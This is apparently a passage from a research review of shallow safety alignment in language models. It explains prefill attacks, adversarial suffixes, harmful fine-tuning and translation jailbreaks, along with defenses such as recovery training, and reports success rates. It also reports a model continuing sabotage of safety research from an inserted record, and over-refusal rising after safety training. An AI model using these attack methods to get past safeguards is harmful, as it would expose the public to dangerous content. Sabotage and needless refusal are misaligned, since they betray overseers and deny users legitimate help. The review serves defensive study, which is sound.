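P(whole answer | x) = P(h₁ | x) · P(rest | x, h₁).

Suppose safety training has reduced the first factor to 0.001 but left the second at 0.9. The model then gives the answer with probability 0.0009, or about once in 1,100 attempts. If someone supplies h₁, the first factor drops out and the probability becomes 0.9, a thousand times higher.

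A model with deeper training might have a second factor of 0.01. Without a prefill, it would give the answer about once in 100,000 attempts. A developer who puts 330 harmful requests to each model should expect 0.3 harmful answers from the shallow one and 0.003 from the deep one, so both will almost certainly look close to perfect. Under a prefill, the shallow model fails 90% of the time and the deep one 1%. A low rate of harmful answers in ordinary testing is therefore very weak evidence of deep training.

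### Why training leaves the gap

Qi and colleagues trace the gap to the training data at each stage. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people wrote. Nobody naturally writes a reply that gives half of a dangerous answer and then refuses, so the model sees refusals only at the start of a reply.

During RLHF, replies that begin a harmful answer become too rare for the reward to correct. If the model begins one in every 1,000 replies to harmful requests, a training run with 10,000 of those replies contains only about ten examples.

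The drift penalty in RLHF does not correct this. The divergence between two models over whole replies is the sum of their divergences at each token, averaged over the replies that the trained model writes:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σₜ E[KL(π(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π₀(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))].

Raising the refusal rate from 10% to 90%, as in the earlier example, incurs a penalty of about 1.76. All of that penalty can come from changing the one token that determines whether the model refuses or answers, because the starting model can already continue a refusal. Teaching the model to stop partway through a harmful answer would add little to the penalty but also bring little reward, because the model rarely writes such an answer.

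### Attacks that aim at the opening

Shallow alignment also explains some attacks that do not involve a prefill. An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless to a human reader, that an attacker appends to a request after a computer search. The best-known search method, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), uses the parameters of an open-weight model to find tokens that make a chosen reply more likely. In principle, the attacker could search for a suffix that makes the full harmful answer likely, but that would require having the answer already. Instead the search usually maximizes

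P(a | x, s),

where s is the suffix and a is a short affirmative opening such as "Sure, here is". Nearly the same target serves for any request, and Qi and colleagues note that researchers have found it easy to optimize. It works as a stand-in for the full answer because a shallowly aligned model tends to continue from the opening. In their tests, GCG succeeded against Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36.5% of the 330 instructions and on 65.6% of requests from AdvBench, another set of harmful requests.

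A shallow refusal can also fail by chance. Another attack exploits this by sampling many replies to the same request with varied sampling settings. If each reply has a 1% chance of not opening with a refusal, 50 independent tries have about a 39% chance of producing at least one such reply. This attack succeeded on 54.9% of the 330 instructions.

Fine-tuning can quickly remove refusals. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, in batches of 64. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The training signal was strongest on the first few tokens of the harmful answers, to which the aligned model had assigned the lowest probabilities, and the model's predictions changed most on those tokens.

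If the first tokens are what such training destroys, protecting them should preserve much of the model's safety. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified training objective. In ordinary fine-tuning, every token of an example has equal weight. In theirs, the weight of token t is

wₜ = 2σ(βₜ · [log π_aligned(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) and π is the model in training. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the model comes to favor the new token more than the aligned model did. A large β makes it shrink quickly. With β = 2, the value for tokens 2 to 5, the weight is down to about 2% once the token has become ten times as probable. With β = 0.1, the value from the sixth token on, it is still 89%.

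After training on the harmful examples, the attack success rate for Llama-2-7B-Chat was 4.6% under this objective and 88.9% under the ordinary one. Legitimate fine-tuning mostly suffered little, although accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The result is good evidence that much of the model's safety depends on the opening tokens. As a defense, the objective can help only a company that runs fine-tuning on its customers' behalf, because someone who has downloaded the model can choose any objective.

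### Teaching a model to recover

If the gap comes from missing data, a developer can try to supply that data. Qi and colleagues built "safety recovery examples", each made of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to produce the refusal after the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer. Text that breaks off partway through an answer and refuses is incoherent as ordinary writing, so it is almost absent from normal training data.

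The full objective is to minimize

α · E[−log π(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)].

The first term rewards the model for refusing after k tokens of harmful text. Half the time k is 0, which gives an ordinary refusal example, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. The second term uses harmless instructions x′ with the original model's replies y′, so that the model keeps its normal behavior. The researchers set α to 0.2. They had no access to Meta's training pipeline, so they fine-tuned the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat with only 256 recovery examples.

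| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG suffix, the 330 instructions | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling, the 330 instructions | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The divergence from the base model also rose at later tokens, as expected if the training had reached them. The model became slightly less useful, with its win rate falling from 51.8% to 49.5% on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares replies to everyday instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. Because it uses everyday instructions, AlpacaEval does not test whether the model had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous.

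The improvement against prefills is large, but the test closely resembled the training. Every prefill in the table is shorter than the 100 tokens covered in training, and all are harmful answers much like those in the recovery examples.

After recovery training, suffixes still succeeded on 18% to 19% of requests, compared with under 5% for prefills. This suggests that suffixes do more than produce an affirmative opening, probably because a suffix stays in the prompt while the model writes the whole reply and can influence later tokens too. The model also remained vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, although in several cases less so than before. Qi and colleagues present the method as a first step that future attacks may defeat.

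### Why later tokens may learn less

Qi and colleagues attributed the gap to what training data leave out. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, June 2026) gives a mathematical reason why training may teach little about later tokens even when the data include them.

They start from the idea that text becomes predictable as it goes on. Few continuations are plausible after "I cannot help with", and the same is true some way into a harmful answer. They call this autoregressive consistency, and assume that for every reply in the safety data, whether refusal or harmful answer, and for any small number ε, there is a position t_c after which the base model gives each next token in the reply a probability above 1 − ε.

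The argument then runs as follows:

1. A model computes a raw score for each possible token, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. When one token already has a probability near 1, small changes in the scores hardly affect the probabilities. Lyu and colleagues prove that the size of this effect is below √(2ε).
2. They assume that the scores themselves respond to the model's parameters by no more than some constant C. Past t_c, the probabilities then respond to the parameters by less than C√(2ε).
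3. Training changes the parameters in proportion to a gradient, which adds up a contribution from every token in the reply. In supervised fine-tuning, each late token contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). If ε is 0.005, that is about a tenth of C.
4. DPO trains on a refusal and a harmful answer together, raising the probability of one and lowering that of the other. Its gradient has the same kind of contributions from both texts, so the late tokens of the harmful answer count for little as well.
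5. One update therefore leaves the late predictions almost as they were. They are still confident, with a slightly larger ε, and the argument applies again to the next update. With a small enough learning rate, the model ends training within a chosen distance of the base model at every position past t_c.

In supervised fine-tuning, the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct token's logit has magnitude 1 − p, where p is the probability the model currently gives that token. The first token of a refusal might have p = 0.01 in the base model, which gives a gradient of magnitude 0.99, compared with 0.01 for a later token with p = 0.99.

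The DPO result is a useful addition to Qi and colleagues' explanation, which depends on training never including a harmful answer in progress. DPO does include complete harmful answers, and Lyu and colleagues give a reason why that might not be enough. Their theorem does not cover RLHF, where the explanation still depends on Qi and colleagues' point about rare replies.

Real models satisfy the central assumption only loosely. Lyu and colleagues measured the next-token probabilities of two base models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens and then leveled off at around 0.5. At that value, ε is 0.5 and √(2ε) is 1, so the bound no longer implies any reduction. They accept that the data support only a soft version of their assumption. An average of 0.5 can still include many near-certain tokens among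 much less certain ones, and the model would learn little from the near-certain tokens. But the mathematics does not establish how much shallower this makes refusal training in a real model.

The theorem's result also depends partly on the condition on the learning rate. This condition limits how far the parameters can move in total during training, and any model whose parameters move only a little stays fairly close to where it began. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds on the early tokens.

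The account does explain why a few hundred recovery examples can change the model's behavior. Each example places a refusal at a point where the model would otherwise probably continue the harmful text. The refusal has a low probability there, so the gradient is large.

Lyu and colleagues also found that, under attack, a model can start by refusing and still produce harmful content later in the same reply. In response, they developed a version of recovery training that covers the whole reply. For each example, the method compares several positions in the reply, picks the one from which the model is most likely to continue harmfully, and trains the model to refuse from there.

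Lyu and colleagues' method worked about as well against prefills as Qi and colleagues' did. Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat with each method, using 50 tokens of harmful text in every example, and tested prefills of 25 to 100 tokens. The attacks succeeded 6.5% to 21.2% of the time with Lyu and colleagues' method and 3.8% to 20.9% with Qi and colleagues'. After further training on plain refusals alone, they succeeded 75.3% to 84.3% of the time, so more of the usual safety data did not help.

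These rates are not comparable with Qi and colleagues' own, because Lyu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the next 50 tokens contained no stock refusal phrase. Souly and colleagues found that this kind of scoring overstated harm the most. Rates within the test can still be compared with each other. With Qi and colleagues' method, the attack success rate more than doubled, from 9.0% at 50 tokens, the length used in training, to 20.9% at 100 tokens. Recovery training seems to extend a model's resistance to about the depth used in training, and somewhat less reliably beyond that.

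### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues had proposed a related account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (November 2025). They also argue that the training signal weakens along the reply, but they attribute this to token position. Later tokens depend on a longer context, which they say dilutes the gradient, while the parameters behind early tokens also receive gradient from many later predictions. In their account, safety training therefore only partly changes the model's preferences. They argue for this mechanism but do not prove it.

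Under the two accounts, a late token that the model does not expect should be hard to learn if position matters, but easy if predictability does. Recovery training is close to a test of this, because it teaches unexpected refusals up to 100 tokens into a reply. 256 examples were enough, which favors the predictability account of Lyu and colleagues.

To locate the unfinished learning, Bach and colleagues count "base-favored tokens", tokens to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. Each model's probabilities add up to 1, so some of these tokens must exist wherever the two models differ, and only their number can be informative. At the first three positions, there were about 45 after harmful requests with an adversarial opening and 30 after harmless ones. From the sixteenth position on, there were about 35 and 25, respectively.

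These counts are hard to interpret. Bach and colleagues read the same measure in two ways, taking the high early counts as a sign of conflict between old and new preferences and the later ones as a sign of too little training. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words. The comparison also paired the Llama 3.1 base model with an aligned model from the earlier Llama 3 release, so some of the differences may be unrelated to safety.

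Their next experiment is more persuasive. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alongside its base model and, at each step of the reply, lowered the score of every token the base model favored, in proportion to the gap between the two models. The success rate of four-token prefills fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 68.0% to 66.8%, and most other benchmarks changed little. The adjustment uses only the difference between the aligned and base models. If exaggerating that difference restores refusals, safety training must have left some trace of refusal in the later tokens. That trace is too weak to produce refusals on its own, so the training's effect there is better described as shallow than absent.

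Running two models at once takes a lot of compute, so Bach and colleagues also built the adjustment into training. The model learns to imitate a "teacher" whose scores are 1.2 times those of the aligned model minus 0.2 times those of the base model. After harmful text, the 100 tokens most favored by the base model get an extra penalty.

| Model | Prefill success before | Prefill success after |
|---|---|---|
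| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

Much of this research relies on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was by far the most resistant of the four models before any added training. It is also the only model on which Bach and colleagues compare their method with Qi and colleagues' recovery training. The results there are nearly the same, with prefill attacks succeeding 0.5% of the time against Bach's method and 0.8% against Qi's. It remains unclear whether Bach's method is better on the three less resistant models. The results on Qwen-2.5 show that a fix that nearly eliminates the problem in one model can leave almost half of it in another.

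In the same comparison, GCG suffixes succeeded 1.6% of the time against the recovery-trained model, far below the 18% to 19% that Qi and colleagues reported. But the success rate without any defense was 51.0%, with a standard deviation of 42.9 points. A suffix search can do very well or very badly depending on the run, so single figures for these attacks deserve little weight.

### Making the decision explicit

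After Bach and colleagues trained Qwen-3-8B, 196 of its 384 replies to prefilled requests were safe and contained explicit reasoning about safety, compared with 9 before. In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, from late 2026, Ma, Liu and colleagues make such reasoning a fixed part of every reply. They accept that the first tokens steer everything after them, and use those tokens to decide whether to comply. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then the label "comply" or "refuse", and then its answer.

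The method targets attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, so that no single message looks alarming. The researchers use reinforcement learning to train the model on conversations they already know to be harmful or harmless. In the simpler version, the model earns a reward of 1 if its final label is correct and an answer follows it, and 0 otherwise, so no judge has to read the answer. Another version uses a judge model and adds a third label, for redirecting the user to something safe.

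With the simpler version, the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. Asking the untrained models to use the same format raised their averages to 66.3% and 71.8%. Training therefore accounted for most of Llama's gain but slightly less than half of Qwen's. Needless refusals also increased markedly. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and Qwen's from 7.2% to 26.4%.

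Ma and colleagues also repeated some of Qi and colleagues' experiments, this time forcing the label. Forcing the untrained models to write "refuse" made every reply safe, just as a refusal opening had made base models look safe. When the label was forced to "comply", the untrained models mostly complied but the trained ones remained much safer, so training had changed the answers as well as the choice of label.

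They then forced the label "refuse" and prefilled the answer after it with harmful text. The untrained models lost most of their safety within a few prefilled tokens. The trained Llama model held up well against short prefills and weakened gradually as they grew longer, while the trained Qwen model did little better than the untrained one. An explicit decision therefore moves the critical point later in the output, but an attacker who can prefill text past that point can still defeat the defense. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claims to attackers who control only the user's messages.

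### Prefill training inside a broader defense

Open-weight models need protection against people who have full control over them. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different attack on such models, in which someone finds the direction in a model's internal activations that separates harmful from harmless requests and edits the parameters to remove it. The main defense is to make the two kinds of request overlap along that direction. To keep a simple prefill from bypassing this defense, Brugere, Jiang and colleagues add a term much like Qi and colleagues' recovery objective. This term trains the model to refuse after an affirmative opening, which is drawn from a pool of 86 and changes at every step. The test uses openings outside that pool.

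They report a harm score from 0 to 1 instead of a success rate. Averaged over eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, the score under prefill fell from 0.339 to 0.036. On Qwen2.5-7B it fell from 0.101 to 0.022, but only to 0.062 without the prefill term. Over-refusal on that model rose from 5.1% to 6.4%.

Another defense in their comparison, latent adversarial training, scored even lower under prefill, averaging 0.003. It disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that the model learns to behave safely anyway. But the smallest Llama model trained this way refused 86% of harmless test requests, and a model that refuses nearly everything will also resist prefills.

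The undefended Qwen2.5-7B scored only 0.101 here, yet Bach and colleagues found an 85.9% success rate on the same model. The two tests used different prompts, scoring and prefills. Brugere and colleagues used short generic openings, while Bach and colleagues wrote longer ones for each request to make the attack as strong as possible. A model that recovers from a few words of agreement may still fail after a sentence or two of the answer, so a low prefill score means little unless we know what the prefill contained.

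None of this training withstands an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Brugere and colleagues fine-tuned the defended versions of Llama-3.2-1B on harmful data for 100 steps. The harm score was 0.717 with their defense and 0.727 without a defense, and the scores for the six other defenses they tried were all within 0.07 of the undefended model's.

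## Prefill in the models of 2026, downloadable and hosted

Researchers developed the defenses against prefills mostly on small models of at most 14 billion parameters. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, tested how well the major open-weight models then available resisted the attack. They tested 50 model configurations from six developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot AI, OpenAI and Z.ai), including models with several hundred billion parameters. Most earlier studies had tried only a few kinds of prefill on a few models.

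### The FAR.AI audit

The main dataset, ClearHarm, has 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Each request has 115 prefills (23 kinds in five wordings each). Another language model wrote most of them, so the attack takes little skill or time.

Two judges had to agree that an attack succeeded. One rated how much the reply would help someone do harm on a scale from 0 to 5, with 4 as the threshold, and the other answered yes or no. The any-of-several rate covers all 115 prefills. The best-kind rate describes an attacker who already knows which kind of prefill works best on a model and tries only the five wordings of that kind.

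Without a prefill, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen3-Next models refused most consistently. DeepSeek-R1 gave a harmful answer to 83% of the requests at least once in 115 attempts. A model can reach that figure while refusing nearly every time, because a harmful answer in about 1.5% of attempts is enough.

With the most effective kind of prefill, GLM-4.7 answered 74% of the requests, and Kimi-K2-Thinking, DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next Instruct and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b each answered over 90%. Nearly all of the recent models answered close to 100% of the requests under at least one of the prefills tried. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, answering about 32% with the most effective kind, but it still answered 75% under at least one prefill.

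In the control runs without a prefill, Kimi-K2-Thinking rarely answered harmful requests, so most of its failures are due to the attack. For DeepSeek-R1, prefills raised the share of requests answered in at least one of several attempts by less than 20 percentage points. Most of the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models also answered many requests without a prefill, so their high rates partly reflect generally weak refusal training.

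### The wording of the prefill and the size of the model

Generic openings that simply agree to the request no longer work very well. Across six recent models, they succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, even with five wordings to choose from. When the opening also named the topic of the request, the average rose to 47.1%. The most successful kind of opening in the audit averaged 73.7%.

Developers may have trained their models against stock openings, or a refusal may be less likely to follow an opening that names the topic. The audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

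Larger models were not generally more resistant than smaller ones from the same family, and in the Qwen3-2507 Thinking family they were more vulnerable. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone will not fix competing objectives. But the comparison uses the any-of-several rate, which was already near 100% for many of the models, so a larger model could resist single attempts better without visibly changing that rate.

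### What reasoning before the answer changes

Many recent models write out their reasoning before their final answer, so they can reconsider the request after the prefill and refuse it. In most of their tests on such models, Struppek and colleagues put the prefill at the start of the reasoning.

DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2-Thinking and the Qwen models often refused in the final answer, but by then the harmful content was usually already in their reasoning. The researchers counted these cases as successful attacks because the content was typically well organized, often as step-by-step instructions. Someone who runs a downloaded model can read all of its reasoning, so a refusal in the final answer doesn't keep the content from them.

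By contrast, gpt-oss-120b usually noted briefly that the request was not allowed and then refused. Its any-of-several rate was only 25% when the prefill targeted the reasoning. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to reason about safety before they answer, which probably explains much of this resistance.

The protection depends on the model reasoning before it answers, and whoever runs the model also controls whether it does. When the researchers bypassed the reasoning and prefilled the final answer, the any-of-several rate was at least 99% for both gpt-oss models. Ma and colleagues found a similar weakness in models that write an explicit decision before answering: an attacker can prefill text past the decision.

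An attacker who bypasses the reasoning tends to get less accurate answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally scored 96.2%, and almost every kind of prefill lowered this by between 10 and 54 percentage points. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, the average loss was smaller, at 14.8 points. Prefill may therefore reduce accuracy less when a harmful request mainly calls for factual recall than when it needs several steps of reasoning.

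Prefills written for a specific model avoided most of this loss. On gpt-oss-120b, one such prefill succeeded on 92.2% of requests and lowered each of the two benchmark scores by less than five points. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, another succeeded on 54.8%, and adjusting it further raised the rate to 83.8%. The researchers had not tuned these prefills extensively, so the rates are not an upper limit. They regard both models as progress over earlier ones, because the general prefills worked less well on the two models' reasoning.

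### How useful the answers are

Both judges in the audit are language models. When the researchers checked replies by hand, they found that the judges had made a few errors in each direction, but none that seemed to change the overall pattern. They did not check whether the harmful answers were correct, because that would take expertise in sensitive fields. They expect most to be largely correct, since the models that gave them are generally accurate on harmless questions.

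The benchmark results support this expectation better for some models than for others. Most kinds of prefill had little effect on the mathematics scores of the two Qwen3-Next models, but prefills that bypassed the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b clearly made it less accurate. The requests in the audit were also fairly general and needed little reasoning, so the success rates are weaker evidence about specialized technical questions, where a wrong detail could make an answer useless.

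Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilling with editing a model's parameters to remove its refusals. With five attempts per request, the edited Qwen3-Next Thinking answered 78.2% of the requests, the edited Qwen3-Next Instruct 91.6% and the edited gpt-oss-120b 98.3%. Trying every kind of prefill on the original models worked about as well.

A third model, GPT-5.2, then compared the best answers from each method for clarity, completeness and depth. For gpt-oss-120b, it rated the prefilled answers higher 86.9% of the time. For the Qwen models, it rated the edited versions higher, 85.8% of the time for Instruct and 92.2% for Thinking. So a developer who made an open-weight model immune to prefills would remove the easiest attack but leave another that works at least as well on some models.

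### Anthropic's withdrawal of prefill

Anthropic once promoted prefill as an ability unique to Claude, useful for keeping the model in character during role play and for formatting its output.

According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, Claude Opus 4.6 launched on February 5, 2026 without support for prefilling. A week earlier, Anthropic had taken structured outputs out of beta for three Claude models. That feature guarantees that a reply follows a fixed data format, so customers already had a replacement for one of the main uses of prefill. Safety is a plausible motive for the withdrawal, but the release notes give no reason.

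The withdrawal applies only to Anthropic's newer models. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to models from many companies.

According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, customers can no longer turn off reasoning in that model or in Claude Fable 5.1, so they cannot use that setting to skip the stage that protected gpt-oss-120b. By default, the service also omits the reasoning text from its responses, so a customer would not see harmful content that appeared only there.

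The service also checks whether a customer has altered the conversation that led to a piece of reasoning. If so, it rejects the request or drops the reasoning, depending on the customer's account and settings. Anthropic extended this check to every account, according to its *Release notes* for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The check makes it harder to combine a model's real reasoning with an invented history, but on Opus 5.5 a customer can still choose to drop the old reasoning and continue from the altered conversation.

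### Prefill results in the system cards

A system card is a developer's report on the tests it ran before releasing a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 distinguishes two forms of prefill. In a partial-turn prefill, the tester writes an incomplete reply and the model finishes it, as in the FAR.AI audit. In a full-turn prefill, the tester inserts complete earlier messages that appear to come from the model. Anthropic calls the partial-turn form more powerful and says outside users generally cannot use it on Opus 4.6 or any newer model.

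Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same parameters, but Fable 5, the public version, runs behind additional filters. Anthropic did most of its alignment testing on Mythos 5 and found it "somewhat more vulnerable" to prefill attacks than other recent Claude models. This finding is about the shared model, so it does not measure how often a prefill would get past Fable 5's filters.

In the main test, AI investigators ran about 2,900 sessions with each model, and another model scored the tested model's behavior from 1 to 10. The investigators could insert harmful messages as if the tested model had written them. On full-turn prefill, Mythos 5 scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older and smaller model, and worse than Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview. These scores depend on the scenarios Anthropic chose, so they are useful for ranking models but are not attack success rates.

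The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found a larger difference in another setting. It gave each model a record of an AI agent that had started to sabotage safety research, and presented the record as the model's own work. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 never sabotaged research in the institute's tests that lacked such a record.

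This resembles a jailbreak in that earlier text presented as the model's own makes bad behavior more likely to continue, but it differs from the usual kind because no user asks for the harmful act. The institute points out that a model may never encounter such a record in real use. But an agent could reach this position by itself, for example if a small misstep escalated or a user's bad intent became clear only partway through a task.

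Anthropic does not explain why the newer model did worse. It asked Mythos Preview to review the assessment, and the published review lists susceptibility to prefill among several regressions. According to the review, Anthropic had expected some of these as likely side effects of improvements elsewhere, but the review does not specify which. Mythos 5 also refused harmless requests less often than Mythos Preview, and a model that is less inclined to refuse might recover less often from a prefill.

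Anthropic's *System Card* for the 5.1 models (September 2026) does not mention prefill in its key findings. It reports less misaligned behavior overall in Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos 5, although Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than Claude Opus 5. These broad results do not show whether resistance to prefills improved.

### What filters outside the model can add

A filter outside the model can stop a harmful answer even when refusal training fails. A prefill works by changing what the model is likely to write next, and a separate classifier that reads the exchange does not have to continue the text. An attack must then defeat both:

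P(harmful answer gets through) = P(model answers) · P(filter misses it | model answers).

If a prefill makes the model answer 90% of the time and the filter misses 5% of those answers, 4.5% of attempts succeed, so an attacker who keeps trying can still get through.

Anthropic ran about 440 sessions designed to elicit misuse from Fable 5 with its filters on. When a filter detects a sensitive topic, the service passes the request to Opus 4.8, which happened in over half of the sessions. Overall, Fable 5 appeared less susceptible to misuse than Opus 4.8 or other recent models. Anthropic concluded from separate tests that the cybersecurity filters are extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

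The additional filters mainly cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. For many other harmful requests, the service relies more on the model's own refusals. The filters also block legitimate work. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge across many fields. Anthropic reduced false alarms for Fable 5.1 but accepts that its filters will still block some harmless requests.

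Passing a blocked request to another model can introduce a new weakness. With this arrangement, Fable 5.1 scored as slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the substitute models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused.

The effect was much stronger in a test of prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material an agent reads. In a coding test with the extra safeguards against this attack turned off, 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. Every success came from a reply by the substitute model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Filters therefore need testing together with whatever replies after they intervene. They add little protection to a downloaded model, since whoever runs it can leave them out.

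### Whether models notice inserted text

A model might resist prefills better if it could recognize that someone else had written part of its reply. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, tested this ability, which they call prefill awareness. They measured detection and resistance separately. Detection is whether the model says, when asked, that earlier text was not its own. Resistance is whether it stops following the inserted text and returns to its usual answer.

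A model may reject a harmful prefill without noticing that someone inserted it, so the researchers used harmless choices, such as between independent and blockbuster video games. They began with 1,527 questions and kept those that a model answered the same way across seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for or against the model's preference in its reasoning, at the start of its answer, or as a complete earlier message.

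Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 9% to 35% of the insertions that contradicted its preferences, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. Balanced accuracy is the average of the rates at which a model correctly identifies inserted and genuine text. At the 35% detection rate, it is about 68%, compared with 50% for guessing. More revealing questions raised detection of inserted reasoning to as much as 95%, so the lower rates partly reflect the questions asked.

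Models did not reliably resist inserted text when they noticed it. When the inserted text began the answer, Opus 4.5 recognized it but still followed it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its own preference without identifying the text as foreign. Across all eight models, the correlation between detection and resistance was 0.08. A mismatch in style mostly affected whether models detected the text, while a mismatch in preference mostly affected whether they resisted it.

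An attacker who imitates a model's style might therefore avoid detection, but training a model to detect insertions might not stop it from following them. The preference questions contained no harmful requests, so they do not show how much a model's awareness of an insertion reduces jailbreak success.

Awareness of prefills also complicates safety tests that use them. In a test similar to the institute's sabotage test, Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of the records of misaligned behavior. The researchers had no genuine examples of such behavior by Opus 4.5, so they could not tell how often it would also have disowned its own misconduct. A model may decline to continue a record because it recognizes that the record was inserted, and the test would then make the model look safer than it is.

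Models can rely on superficial clues when judging whether a text is their own. In ordinary software tasks, the testing program had added hidden formatting tags to some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the text was not its own. Removing the tags changed the results substantially. GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful work as their own than failed work. Opus 4.6 disowned nearly everything, including most of its own successful work.

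Comparisons between models in prefill tests therefore need some caution. Mythos 5 may have continued sabotage more often than earlier Claude models because it is more willing to do so, less likely to treat the inserted record as foreign, or both. Wang and colleagues recommend that developers make inserted text more realistic in high-stakes tests and report detection and resistance separately.

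## Translating requests into low-resource languages, the 2023 experiments

Anyone with a chat window can send a translated request, whereas prefilling a reply requires control over how the model runs. In October 2023, three research groups separately reported that safety-trained models gave more harmful answers in other languages than in English. A fourth group finished its first experiments in August 2023 and published in January 2024. Developers have since replaced the models in all four studies.

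### Twelve languages on one version of GPT-4

Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate all 520 AdvBench requests into 12 languages. They sent the translations, with no jailbreak prompt added, to gpt-4-0613, the latest stable version of GPT-4 at the time, which was set to always output the most likely next token. They then translated the replies back into English and labeled them by hand.

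| Language | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96% | 99.04% | 0.00% |
| **Low-resource, at least one of four** | **79.04%** | | |
| Zulu | 53.08% | 17.12% | 29.80% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.08% | 45.19% | 11.73% |
| Hmong | 28.85% | 4.62% | 66.53% |
| Guarani | 15.96% | 18.27% | 65.77% |
| **Middle tier, at least one of four** | **21.92%** | | |
| Bengali | 13.27% | 80.77% | 5.96% |
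| Thai | 10.38% | 85.96% | 3.66% |
| Hebrew | 7.12% | 91.92% | 0.96% |
| Ukrainian | 2.31% | 95.96% | 1.73% |
| **High-resource, at least one** | **10.96%** | | |
| Hindi | 6.54% | 91.92% | 1.54% |
| Arabic | 3.65% | 93.85% | 2.50% |
| Mandarin | 2.69% | 95.96% | 1.35% |
| Italian | 0.58% | 99.23% | 0.19% |

GPT-4 answered five of the 520 requests in English and 276 in Zulu. When the researchers sorted the requests into 16 topics, the low-resource languages together had the highest success rate on 15 of them. They tied with the mid-resource languages on the remaining topic, child sexual abuse material, and Thai accounted for many of the mid-resource successes there.

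Yong and colleagues interpret the result as mismatched generalization, meaning that GPT-4 had learned enough Zulu to answer requests but its refusal training had not carried over. They acknowledge that they showed how the attack works but not why, since OpenAI had not published how GPT-4 learned these languages. They told OpenAI about the attack before publishing. Keeping it secret would probably not have prevented its use for long, since Google's translation service already covered 77 low-resource languages and charged two cents per 1,000 characters.

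### Where the 79% comes from

The study's best-known result is that translating requests into low-resource languages got past GPT-4's safety training 79% of the time. This rate counts a request as successful if it worked in at least one of Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. No single language came close to 79%, and the average across the four was 35%.

If success in one language had no bearing on success in another, the chance of at least one success would be

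1 − (1 − 0.5308)(1 − 0.4308)(1 − 0.2885)(1 − 0.1596) ≈ 0.84.

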